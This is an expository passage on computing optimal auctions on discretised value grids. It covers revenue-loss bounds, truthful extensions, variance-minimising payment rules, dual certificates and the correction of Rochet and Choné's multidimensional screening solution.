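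The same remedy works for longer menus. *The Root of Revenue Continuity* (Hart and Nisan, 2025) shows that a uniform discount η on all prices, already used to guard against solver errors, also limits the revenue lost when buyers' values lie off the grid.

Suppose a grid type g buys an entry with price p, and a real buyer v has values that differ from g's by a total of d over all items. After the discount, v chooses an entry whose original price was q. At the original prices, g preferred her own entry, so v could gain at most d by switching from it to another. By the same argument as before, with d in place of the regret, p − q is at most d/η. If R is the revenue on the grid and δ is the average of d, the discounted menu earns at least (1 − η)(R − δ/η). This bound is highest at η = √(δ/R), where the loss is at most 2√(δR) − δ.

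This guarantee is weak on practical grids. With 20 midpoints per item, δ is 0.025 and R is about 0.57, so the guaranteed revenue is only 0.36. A designer does better to compute the menu's revenue directly under the continuous distribution, try several discounts, and keep the one that gives the most revenue. A truthful mechanism achieves that revenue, so it is a lower bound on the optimum.

Hart and Nisan also show that if one distribution can be turned into another by moving values by δ on average, summed over the items, the square roots of their optimal revenues differ by at most √δ. For the benchmark with two uniform items, this bound guarantees an error below 0.005 with about 44,000 midpoints per item. The bound of Giannakopoulos and Hahn needed over 600,000 values.

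No bound proportional to δ is possible, even for one item. If the buyer always has value 1, the seller earns 1. If the value is instead 1 − ε with probability ε and 1 otherwise, the average value falls by only ε², but the best revenue falls by ε, because the seller must either cut the price to 1 − ε or lose the sale with probability ε.

### Several bidders

When several bidders choose from menus, they may choose the same item. Lundy and Fu show that a DSIC rule on a grid still has a DSIC extension if the seller can always give any bidder less than the rule prescribes. The extension keeps the payments of the grid types and satisfies ex post IR.

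In one such extension, a bidder chooses from her menu if all her rivals have grid values, and gets nothing otherwise. Nobody can gain by lying, and no item goes to two bidders. But with continuous values almost every bidder has a rival off the grid, so the seller would almost never sell anything. The theorem guarantees truthfulness but does not guarantee any level of revenue under the continuous distribution.

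If the seller cannot withhold items, a DSIC extension may not exist, for example when every job needs a worker or every person must receive a house. The must-sell auction of Okada and Mikami has such a constraint, but its formula already covers all values in the interval.

In Lundy and Fu's counterexample, one bidder's outcome limits what the other can get. Values and outcomes have three coordinates, and the rival may be type A = (1, 0, 0) or type D = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). When the first bidder has a certain value between the grid points, DSIC fixes her outcome against each rival type. Type A must then get (1, 1, 0), and type D must get (2, 2, 0) or (4, 4, 0). If D gets (2, 2, 0), switching from A's outcome to D's is worth 1 to type A and 2/3 to type D. The price difference must therefore be at least 1 to stop A from reporting D, but at most 2/3 to stop D from reporting A, which is impossible.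 The outcome (4, 4, 0) leads to the same contradiction. A larger version of the example also rules out extensions with lotteries.

Extending a rule to the types between grid points can greatly reduce revenue. Suppose one buyer must receive exactly one of k options. Usually she values every option at 1, but occasionally she values a single option at 1 and the others at 0. If the rule covers only these types, the seller can always charge 1. The types in between include one who values every option at 1/k. That type cannot pay more than 1/k, and the common type can imitate her, so the seller earns little more than 1/k. If the seller could turn buyers away, the rule would exclude the low-value type.

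Another approach has each bidder report the grid type of her cell and accepts some regret. If a bidder's values differ from those of her grid type by a total of d, she can gain at most d by reporting a different type. *Simple and Nearly Optimal Multi-Item Auctions* (2012) uses this method for deterministic mechanisms. It rounds values down to multiples of ε to keep an integer program small, so the resulting mechanism is only approximately truthful.

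A conversion can then remove the regret. In the simplest case, the allocation is compatible with truthful reporting and only the payments are slightly wrong. The conversion lowers each type's payment by the largest total gain along any chain of lies that starts with that type, where each type in the chain reports the next. No type can then gain by lying. If no single lie gained more than ε before the change, no payment falls by more than (T − 1)ε, where T is the number of types. For 400 types and ε = 10⁻⁸, the size of a solver's tolerance, payments fall by at most 0.000004. For ε = 0.05, the largest rounding error with 20 midpoints for each of two items, the bound is about 20, which is too large to be useful.

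No payments can make an allocation truthful if, for example, two types would have a higher total value with each other's allocations. If the types are equally likely, the seller can swap their outcomes (a rotation). This leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged, so nothing changes for the rivals. In *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss*, Conitzer, Feng and colleagues (2020) alternate between rotations and payment cuts until the mechanism is exactly BIC. Types with different probabilities can exchange fractions of their outcomes.

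Conitzer and colleagues' conversion never lowers the bidders' total value and loses a small fixed amount of revenue. They prove that their bound on this loss is the best possible for a conversion that preserves total value. An earlier conversion by Bei and Huang preserved total value but had no revenue guarantee. Others lost some total value, as well as a fraction of revenue plus a fixed amount.

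Earlier conversions with revenue guarantees needed exponential time. *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2019) gives two conversions that run in polynomial time. The new conversions only need to query the original mechanism, so they also work if it is a computer program without a usable formula.

### Rounding up does not bound the revenue from several items

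With one item, higher values can only raise the optimal revenue, as *Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items* (2012) explains. Rounding each value down to the lower end of its grid cell therefore gives a lower bound on the optimal revenue, and rounding up to the upper end gives an upper bound. For two uniform bidders and ten cells, the bounds are 0.415 and 0.49, and the true optimum is 0.417.

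Hart and Reny showed in 2015 that the optimal revenue from several items can fall when values rise. Suppose one buyer has the following values for two items:

- (1, 1) with probability 1/4;
- (1, 2) with probability 1/6;
- (1.01, 2) with probability 1/12;
- (2, 3) with probability 1/2.

The seller can charge 1 for item 1, 1.99 for item 2 and 3.99 for both. If indifferent buyers take the most expensive of their best options, she earns 2.7425.

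Rounding the values up to the grid 1, 2, 3 turns (1.01, 2) into (2, 2). The best menu for the rounded distribution charges 1, 2 and 4, and earns 8/3, or about 2.667. A dual certificate proves that no mechanism does better on this grid. It puts multiplier 1/3 on the constraint that (2, 3) must not report (1, 2), 1/6 on (2, 3) reporting (2, 2), 1/4 on (2, 2) reporting (1, 1), and 1/2 on each of the participation constraints of (1, 1) and (1, 2). The intended upper bound is therefore below what the seller can earn from the original distribution. Revenue falls because the buyer rounded up to (2, 2) takes item 1 for 1 instead of paying 2 for item 2.

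Payments that rise with values on the grid may not do so once the auction is extended to all values. Hart and Nisan adapt an example of Hart and Reny in which item 1 costs 10, item 2 costs 20 and both together cost 40. On a grid of four types, higher values always go with higher payments. But every truthful extension to all values makes a buyer with values (1, 21) pay 20 and a buyer with higher values (20, 29) pay only 10.

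Rounding values up bounds the revenue from mechanisms in which a buyer with higher values never pays less, because their revenue cannot fall when values rise. However, *Monotonic Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods* (2022) gives distributions for which these mechanisms earn a bounded amount while the optimal revenue is infinite. A general upper bound, like the one Jiang and colleagues computed for two bidders, has to come from multipliers that are valid for all values.

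Rounding up still gives a bound in some settings between one item and several. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Single-Minded Agents* (Devanur, Goldner and colleagues, 2020) studies buyers who have one value and one interest, such as internet access alone, internet with a phone line, or internet with television. Someone who only wants internet access is happy with any of the three. The paper solves a linear program on a grid with step δ, placing each cell's probability at the cell's upper end. It then turns the program's multipliers into multipliers for the continuous problem, which proves that the grid optimum V is an upper bound. For the lower bound, it discounts the grid menu by √δ and lets real buyers choose from it. If all buyers measure value on the same scale, the true optimum lies between (1 − √δ)V − √δ and V. With δ = 0.0001, this interval has width 0.01V + 0.01.

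### How fast the error shrinks

The root in these bounds comes from buyers who switch between menu entries. For a single item, the error is often proportional to the step. Gonczarowski, Immorlica and colleagues (2021), in *Revenue Maximization for Buyers with Outside Options*, consider one buyer who gives up a private outside option by taking part. If her value for the item and her outside option each move by at most ε, the optimal revenue changes by at most 3ε. When all values are between 0 and 1, rounding the item's value down to a multiple of ε and restricting allocations to multiples of ε together lower revenue by at most 4ε. The buyer's true value for the item is at least her rounded value, so the mechanism earns at least the revenue computed on the grid.

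If shares of a divisible item must be multiples of Δ, the errors per bidder described earlier add up. Greenwald and colleagues show that the revenue from n bidders then changes by order nΔ when payments are linear and by order n√Δ when c(p) = p². For example, with c(p) = p² and 100 bidders who all have a known value of 1, the best division gives each bidder 1% of the item and raises 100·√0.01 = 10. If the smallest share is 2%, the seller can serve only 50 bidders and raises 50·√0.02 ≈ 7.07.

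A better grid can also make the error shrink faster as points are added. Bahamou, Besbes and Mouchtaki (2024), in *Fast Revenue Maximization*, study a seller who knows only what fraction of buyers accepted a few past prices and wants to guarantee the largest possible share of the optimal revenue, whatever the true distribution. The value of their linear program is always a valid guarantee, and with M grid points it is below the best possible guarantee by order 1/M. An earlier method for a single past price had an error of order 1/√M.

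Some proven rates are too slow to be useful in practice. *Extreme-Value Theorems for Optimal Multidimensional Pricing* (2011) sets prices for a buyer who wants only one item. It multiplies all values by 1 + δ, rounds them down to a geometric grid, and scales the resulting prices back down. The optimal revenue after this change is at least a fraction 1 − 3δ^(1/8) of the original. Guaranteeing 90% of the original revenue requires a δ of about 1.5·10⁻¹².

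Other results prove convergence but give no rate. In the model of *Coarse Screening* (2026), the allocation and payment depend on the buyer's report and on the random result of an experiment that the report triggers. As the number of equally spaced types grows, some subsequence of the optimal mechanisms converges to a mechanism for all values. The whole sequence converges if the continuous problem has only one solution. If it has several, the optimal mechanism may keep switching between approximations of them as the grid gets finer, so a designer who sees the allocation change from grid to grid should check whether the revenue has settled.

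## Testing the computed optimum against a closed-form rule

A formula covers a whole class of distributions, where a solver's answer covers only one, and anyone can evaluate it without a solver. Formulas often start as guesses based on a plot of the solver's output or on a similar problem with a known solution, and the grid program is a good way to test them.

The designer inserts the closed-form candidate rule into the program and checks that it satisfies the constraints. She then compares its objective value with the computed optimum on increasingly fine grids. She also compares its total revenue with the solver's at each value profile, and the solver's multipliers with those the theory predicts. Comparing individual payments can mislead her because several payment rules may be optimal.

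### Two bidders with different distributions

Bojko and colleagues minimise revenue variance under interim IR with nonnegative payments, so losers may have to pay but the seller never pays anyone. The program is the same as for ex post IR, except that it drops the upper bounds on payments. In their example, bidder 1's value is uniform on [0,1], bidder 2's value is at most v with probability v², and the higher value wins. The payment identity gives expected payments z_1(v) = 2v³/3 and z_2(v) = v²/2, so average revenue is 1/6 + 1/4 = 5/12.

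Under winner-pays-bid, bidder 1 pays 2v/3 when she wins and bidder 2 pays v/2. The second moment of revenue is 4/45 + 1/10 = 0.1889. Bojko and colleagues found a better rule. It assigns each bidder a number that depends on her value,

π_1(v) = 0.577v for v ≤ 0.931, and 2v³/3 above that,

π_2(v) = 0.537v,

and the bidder with the larger number pays it, whoever gets the item. The other bidder pays nothing. (The exact constants are 1/√3, (3/4)^(1/4) and (4/3)^(1/4)/2.)

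Bidder 1 therefore pays whenever v_2 is at most 1.075·v_1. When v_1 is at most 0.931, this happens with probability 1.155·v_1², so her average payment is 0.577·1.155·v_1³ = 2v_1³/3, as required. When v_1 is above 0.931, she always pays. Bidder 2 pays with probability 0.931·v_2, so the average payment is v_2²/2.

Under the new rule, bidder 2 wins narrowly and bidder 1 pays in 4.6% of auctions. When bidder 1 has value 0.9, revenue under winner-pays-bid is 0.6 if bidder 2 has value 0.85 and 0.475 if bidder 2 has value 0.95. Under the new rule, it is 0.52 in both cases.

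The new rule has a second moment of 0.1863, only 1.4% below that of winner-pays-bid, but the square of the average revenue, 0.1736, makes up most of both second moments. The variance falls 17%, from 0.0153 to 0.0127.

A small error in average revenue can hide this improvement. An error of 0.003 in the designer's figure changes its square by 0.0025, almost as much as the 0.0026 difference between the two rules. On a grid of ten midpoints with the continuous formulas for z_1 and z_2, average revenue is 0.4146 instead of 5/12 (0.4167), so subtracting (5/12)² from the grid's second moment understates the variance by 0.0017.

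### Putting the candidate on the grid

Applying the candidate's formulas at the grid values to evaluate it violates the constraints. On the ten-midpoint grid, bidder 1 with value 0.55 pays whenever bidder 2's grid value is at most 0.591. This has probability 0.36 on the grid and 0.349 with continuous values, so her interim payment is 3% too high. The designer may reject a correct formula because of this error.

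The designer can avoid this problem by averaging the candidate's payments over all the profiles in each pair of cells and replacing z_i(v_k) in the constraints with the average of z_i over cell k. The averaged candidate then satisfies every constraint exactly, and its average revenue is exactly 5/12 on every grid.

The same step turns any feasible rule for continuous values into a feasible rule for the grid. By Jensen's inequality, averaging cannot raise the second moment, so the grid optimum is never above the continuous optimum. The true optimum therefore lies between the grid optimum and the candidate's second moment. (In the ex post IR program, the upper bounds on payments need the same averaging.)

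For this example, the optimality conditions are simple enough that the grid program can be solved by hand. The last two columns show how far the two rules' second moments (0.1863 and 0.1889) lie above the grid optimum.

| Cells per bidder | Grid optimum | Gap to Bojko and colleagues' rule | Gap to winner-pays-bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1842 | 0.0021 | 0.0047 |
| 10 | 0.1855 | 0.0008 | 0.0034 |
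| 20 | 0.1862 | 0.0001 | 0.0027 |

The gap to the new rule shrinks towards zero. The gap to winner-pays-bid levels off near 0.0026, so winner-pays-bid is not optimal. With only a single ten-cell grid, the designer could not have told whether a gap of 0.0008 came from the grid or from the candidate rule.

The grid solution can also prove that a candidate rule is not optimal. Multiplying each payment of bidder i by z_i(v_i) divided by the average of z_i over the grid cell containing v_i gives a rule with the correct interim payment for every value, not only those on the grid. If this rule has a lower second moment than the candidate, the candidate is not optimal, regardless of the grid's resolution.

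### Total revenue and multipliers

Total revenue is unique at the optimum, so the solver's revenue and the averaged candidate's should agree at every profile as the grid gets finer. If R is the solver's revenue and R′ the revenue of another feasible rule, the second moment of R′ exceeds that of R by at least the average of (R − R′)². From the second-moment gaps in the table, the root-mean-square difference between the two revenues is therefore at most √0.0008 ≈ 0.03 with ten cells and about 0.012 with twenty.

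The multipliers allow a sharper test. Without upper bounds on payments, the optimality conditions are 2R(v) = λ_i(v_i) where bidder i pays and 2R(v) ≥ λ_i(v_i) where she pays nothing. Revenue at each profile is therefore half of the largest multiplier, and only a bidder with the largest multiplier pays. The solver's rule has the same form as Bojko and colleagues' rule, with λ_i/2 in place of π_i.

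Bojko and colleagues prove the converse. For any functions π_i, let P* be the rule in which the bidder with the largest π_i(v_i) pays that amount and the others pay nothing. If P* has the required interim payments, then for every convex function g, no rule with nonnegative payments and the same interim payments has a lower average of g(R).

Let M be the largest π_i(v_i), which is the revenue under P*, and R the revenue under another rule P. As in the proof for ex post IR, it is enough to show that g′(M)(R − M) is not negative on average. For each bidder, split the derivative:

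g′(M) = g′(π_i(v_i)) + [g′(M) − g′(π_i(v_i))].

The first term depends only on v_i, so it contributes nothing, as before. The bracket is never negative, and it is zero wherever P*_i is positive, because M then equals π_i. This leaves the average of the bracket times P_i, which cannot be negative since P_i ≥ 0.

The proof does not refer to who gets the item. Winner-pays-bid remains optimal under interim IR when bidders are identical and the highest value wins, because the winner then also has the highest bid. In the example, bidder 2 can win with a lower bid than bidder 1's.

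For the variance, g(R) = R², so half of each of the solver's multipliers, divided by the probability of the bidder's value as before, should converge to π_i. With ten cells, the results in the cell around 0.75 are 0.441 for bidder 1 and 0.404 for bidder 2, where the formulas give 0.433 and 0.403. In the cell around 0.45, both results are 0.252, while the formulas give 0.260 and 0.242.

The line v_2 = 1.075·v_1 separates the profiles where bidder 1 pays from those where bidder 2 pays, and it runs through the cells on the diagonal. When both bidders are in the same low cell, both therefore have to pay something, which forces their multipliers to be equal. With twenty cells, the multipliers for values above 0.7 are within about 1% of the formulas.

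Bojko and colleagues also prove that suitable functions π_i exist whenever the interim payments are continuous and strictly increasing. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no formula, but it does give an equation that any guess must satisfy, in which z_i(v_i) equals π_i(v_i) times the probability that every rival has a smaller π.

### A test in which the variance is zero

With several items, revenue can be constant even though the seller never pays anyone. In the earlier example with two items and three uniform bidders, the highest bidder pays (2 − v_(2))/4 and the second-highest pays v_(2)/4, where v_(2) is the second-highest value. Revenue is always 1/2. A bidder with value v has an average payment of

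∫₀^v (2 − u)/4 · 2u du + (v/4)·2v(1 − v) = v² − (2/3)v³,

which is the interim payment that the identity requires.

Bojko and colleagues extend this to any k ≥ 2 identical items and n > k identical bidders whose virtual value rises with their value. The lowest winner pays an amount ψ that depends on her value, and the other winners share the rest of the average revenue equally. A linear differential equation determines ψ, and most of the proof shows that ψ stays between zero and the average revenue. For two items and n uniform bidders, the solution is ψ(v) = (n − 2)v/(n + 1), so the highest bidder pays (n − 2)(2 − v_(2))/(n + 1). With n = 3, this gives the payments above.

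The optimal variance is zero on every grid, even one with two cells, because averaging a constant over cells leaves it constant. A computed variance clearly above the solver's tolerance therefore means the code contains an error. Every multiplier should equal 1.

The payments, however, should not be compared. Splitting a constant revenue of 1/2 among the bidders is the same problem as dividing one item among them. A bidder's average share has to be 2z(v) = 2v² − (4/3)v³, and Border's condition for these shares is

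1 − 2t³ + t⁴ ≤ 1 − t³, for all t between 0 and 1.

The condition holds with slack except at the ends, so many divisions of the payments satisfy it. An interior-point solver will typically return one in which even the bidder who doesn't get an item pays something.

With one item and two uniform bidders, revenue cannot be constant, because it would have to be 1/3 and a bidder with value 1 has to pay 1/2 on average.

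### Dual certificates

Agreement between the computed optimum and the closed-form rule on several grids supports the rule but does not prove that it is optimal. Multipliers can supply the proof, because they can be used to combine the constraints into a bound that no mechanism can beat.

The buyer with value 2 or 3, each with probability 1/2, is the simplest example. Let x_2 and x_3 be her chances of getting the item and p_2 and p_3 her payments. The participation constraint for value 2 and the constraint that value 3 must not report 2 are

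2x_2 − p_2 ≥ 0 and (3x_3 − p_3) − (3x_2 − p_2) ≥ 0.

Adding 1 times the participation constraint and 1/2 times the incentive constraint to the revenue p_2/2 + p_3/2 cancels all the payments. Revenue is therefore at most x_2/2 + 3x_3/2, which is at most 2. A price of 2 earns exactly 2, so it is optimal. The weights 1 and 1/2 are a dual certificate, which can be checked without a solver.

Variance has a similar certificate. For any nonnegative functions π_i, whatever their origin, every rule with nonnegative payments and interim payments z_i satisfies

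E[R²] ≥ 2 Σ_i E[π_i(v_i) z_i(v_i)] − E[M²], where M is the largest π_i(v_i).

This follows from R² ≥ 2RM − M² and from RM ≥ Σ_i π_i P_i, which holds because M ≥ π_i for every i and payments are nonnegative. Using half of the ten-cell multipliers as step functions gives a bound of 0.1855 for continuous values, so the candidate's second moment is within 0.0008 of the optimum. Rounding the multipliers keeps the bound valid but may weaken it slightly. With the exact formulas for π_1 and π_2, the bound is 0.1863, equal to the candidate's second moment, which proves that the candidate is optimal.

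For one buyer with uniform values, Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias obtain geometric certificates. With one item, if a function y on [0,1] starts at 0, ends at 1 and never has a slope above 2, the area under it is an upper bound on revenue. The area is smallest when y stays at 0 until 1/2 and then rises with slope 2. It is then 1/4, which equals the revenue from a price of 1/2.

With J items there is one such function per item, and their slopes may add up to at most J + 1 at any point. For more than two items, the paper gives no explicit solution because no natural one was found. It proves its auction optimal for up to six items by showing that suitable functions exist and applying complementary slackness. Under this condition, a mechanism and a set of multipliers are both optimal if each multiplier is zero wherever its constraint is slack.

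### Learning certificates for several bidders

With several bidders and items, no formula for the multipliers is available, and on a fine grid the program has too many multipliers to list. Jiang and colleagues therefore train a neural network to produce them. Their certificates apply only to DSIC auctions, so a BIC auction might earn more.

The multipliers must make the payments cancel, as in the example with one buyer. This condition can be pictured as probability flowing through the types. The inflow to each type is its own probability plus the multipliers on the constraints that stop other types from reporting it. All of this flows on to the types it must not report or to an exit, which represents staying out. In the example, 1/2 flows from type 3 to type 2, and 1 flows from type 2 to the exit. If inflow and outflow differ at any type, the payments don't cancel and the bound is infinite.

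Given the rivals' values, the network outputs the fractions of each type's flow that go to other types and to the exit. The fractions are nonnegative and sum to 1, and at least a small share ε goes to the exit. All flow therefore leaves eventually, so a system of linear equations uniquely determines the amount passing through each type. Multiplying this amount by the fractions gives the multipliers. The flow balances for any network parameters, so poor training can loosen the bound but cannot make it invalid.

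Let λ(s, t) be the multiplier on the constraint that type s must not report t. The virtual value of item j for type t is then

t_j − (1/f(t)) Σ_s λ(s, t)(s_j − t_j).

The bound is the sum of each item's highest nonnegative virtual value, averaged over profiles. Training lowers this number on sampled profiles.

To extend the grid result to continuous values, Jiang and colleagues place the grid values at the upper ends of equal cells and spread each multiplier evenly over its cells. For uniform values, a bidder's virtual value is then the grid virtual value minus the distance from her value up to the next grid value. With one buyer, one item and ten cells, the optimal revenue on the grid is 0.30, the corrected upper bound is 0.275, and the true optimum is 0.25. With twenty cells, the corrected bound is 0.2625.

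For two bidders and two items with uniform values, they report the following bounds.

| Values per item | Bound for the grid | Bound for continuous values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5625 | 1.1861 |
| 4 | 1.2276 | 1.0422 |
| 8 | 1.0582 | 0.9597 |
| 10 | 1.0234 | 0.9437 |
| 12 | 1.0000 | 0.9342 |
| 25 | 0.9433 | 0.9117 |
| 50 | 0.9082 | 0.8919 |

The last bound is 0.016 above the 0.876 that GemNet's auction earns. Extrapolating linearly from the last two rows would give 0.872, which is less than GemNet's revenue and therefore not a valid upper bound. Relative to the change in cell width, the bound falls almost twice as fast between 25 and 50 values as between 10 and 25. Only the runs with 50 values used a more compact type of network, which may account for part of the drop.

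For the three-bidder bound of 1.120, the paper's appendix gives the grid as 50 values per item in one place and 35 in another.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the method against known formulas. It matched the optimal revenue to four decimals in all seven auctions they tried with two items, two possible values and up to eight bidders. For one buyer and two items with uniformly distributed values, the optimal revenue is 0.549, and the method gave a bound of 0.558 with 50 values per item and 0.552 with 200.

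The result is weaker for other distributions. With the density 2(1 − v) on [0,1], the bounds are 0.588 for two bidders and 0.760 for three, and GemNet earns 0.558 and 0.733. These bounds hold only on the grid. For continuous values, they need a correction that shrinks with the cell width, which the reported figures do not include. The paper's general limit on this correction is 16,000 with two bidders, two items, cells of width 0.02 and the final ε of 5·10⁻⁶, which is too large to be much help in practice. The designer would have to calculate the actual correction from the multipliers.

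### How a computation corrected a formula

In 1998 Rochet and Choné published a solution to a pricing problem that became a standard example of selling to consumers who differ in two respects. A monopolist sells goods with two quality attributes, y_1 and y_2. A consumer of type (x_1, x_2) values a good at x_1y_1 + x_2y_2, and the good costs (y_1² + y_2²)/2 to produce. Types are uniformly distributed on the square [a, a + 1]². As with several items, the unknown is the consumer's utility u, a convex function of her type whose partial derivatives are the attributes of the good she buys.

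Their solution divides the square by two straight lines along which x_1 + x_2 is constant. For a = 5, consumers with x_1 + x_2 below 10.10 buy nothing. Between 10.10 and 10.82 the seller bunches consumers, so everyone with the same x_1 + x_2 buys the same good. Above 10.82 each type buys a different good.

In this last region the second derivatives of u in the two directions must add up to 3. An equation of this kind allows one condition on each part of the border, such as the level of u or its slope. Rochet and Choné needed both the level and the slope to match along the upper line, and in general no solution satisfies both.

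One natural check does not reveal the error. If the second derivatives of u add up to 3, then 3 times the area of the region must equal the total outward slope of u along its border. With Rochet and Choné's line, both sides equal 2 for every a, even though the balance cannot hold at every point.

Several researchers solved the problem numerically over the following years. Mirebeau's simulations, published in 2016, showed that the border between bunched and individually served consumers is not straight. McCann and Zhang write in *A duality and free boundary approach to adverse selection* (2023) that these simulations prompted them to re-examine the formula. In *Comment on "Ironing, sweeping, and multidimensional screening"* (2023), they show that the formula contradicts Rochet and Choné's own claim that the good changes continuously with the consumer's type.

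The formula had missed a segment of the market near the left and bottom edges of the square, where bunches start at the edge, end inside the square, and vary in both direction and length. In these bunches, the good depends on which attribute the consumer cares about more, unlike in the bunches Rochet and Choné described. McCann and Zhang describe the corrected solution through a differential equation for these bunches and a border that has to be found along with u. The excluded region is the same as in the original formula.

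They also supply a certificate. A convex function u with slopes y(x) is optimal exactly when every other admissible utility function w satisfies

∫ [x·∇w(x) − w(x) − y(x)·∇w(x)] dx ≤ 0,

with equality when w = u. Using this condition, they prove that any convex solution of their equations whose regions have sufficiently regular borders is the unique optimum. They did not prove that such a solution exists.

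McCann, Rankin and Zhang (2024), in *The monopolist's free boundary problem in the plane*, revised in October 2026, confirm the corrected solution for a ≥ 11/2 − √2, or about 4.1. They also find that for small positive a, the bunches Rochet and Choné described disappear and only those the formula had missed remain. They say all previous work had overlooked that the bunches Rochet and Choné described can disappear. At a = 0 there is no bunching.

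These results assume that the slopes of u change at a bounded rate all the way to the edge of the square. An earlier version claimed to prove this for all polygons, but Lucas O'Brien noticed a gap in the proof, and the authors found a triangle for which the claim fails. They believe it holds for the squares but have not proved it.

### When a wrong formula agrees

A formula can pass every numerical test on a family of examples and still be wrong outside it. Suppose a designer tests the claim that winner-pays-bid always minimises variance under interim IR, but uses only identical bidders. The gap shrinks to zero for every distribution she tries, because winner-pays-bid is optimal when bidders are identical and the highest value wins. A single example with non-identical bidders refutes the claim. Similarly, a test of the corrected screening solution at a = 5 would not reveal that some of its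 bunches disappear when a is close to zero.

A comparison also cannot detect a constraint that both the program and the candidate rule omit. In the example with two different bidders, bidder 1 with value 0.9 pays 0.52 even when a rival with value 0.95 wins the item. If bidders can refuse to pay when they lose, this rule is infeasible and winner-pays-bid is optimal. The program without upper bounds will still confirm the rule on every grid.

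Close agreement also does not rule out a slightly different formula. For one buyer with two uniform items, the learned bound with 50 values per item is 0.009 above the revenue of the optimal menu. That gap is larger than the menu's gain over the best bundle price. With 200 values per item, the gap is still 0.003. Only a certificate that exactly equals the candidate's revenue rules out a better menu.
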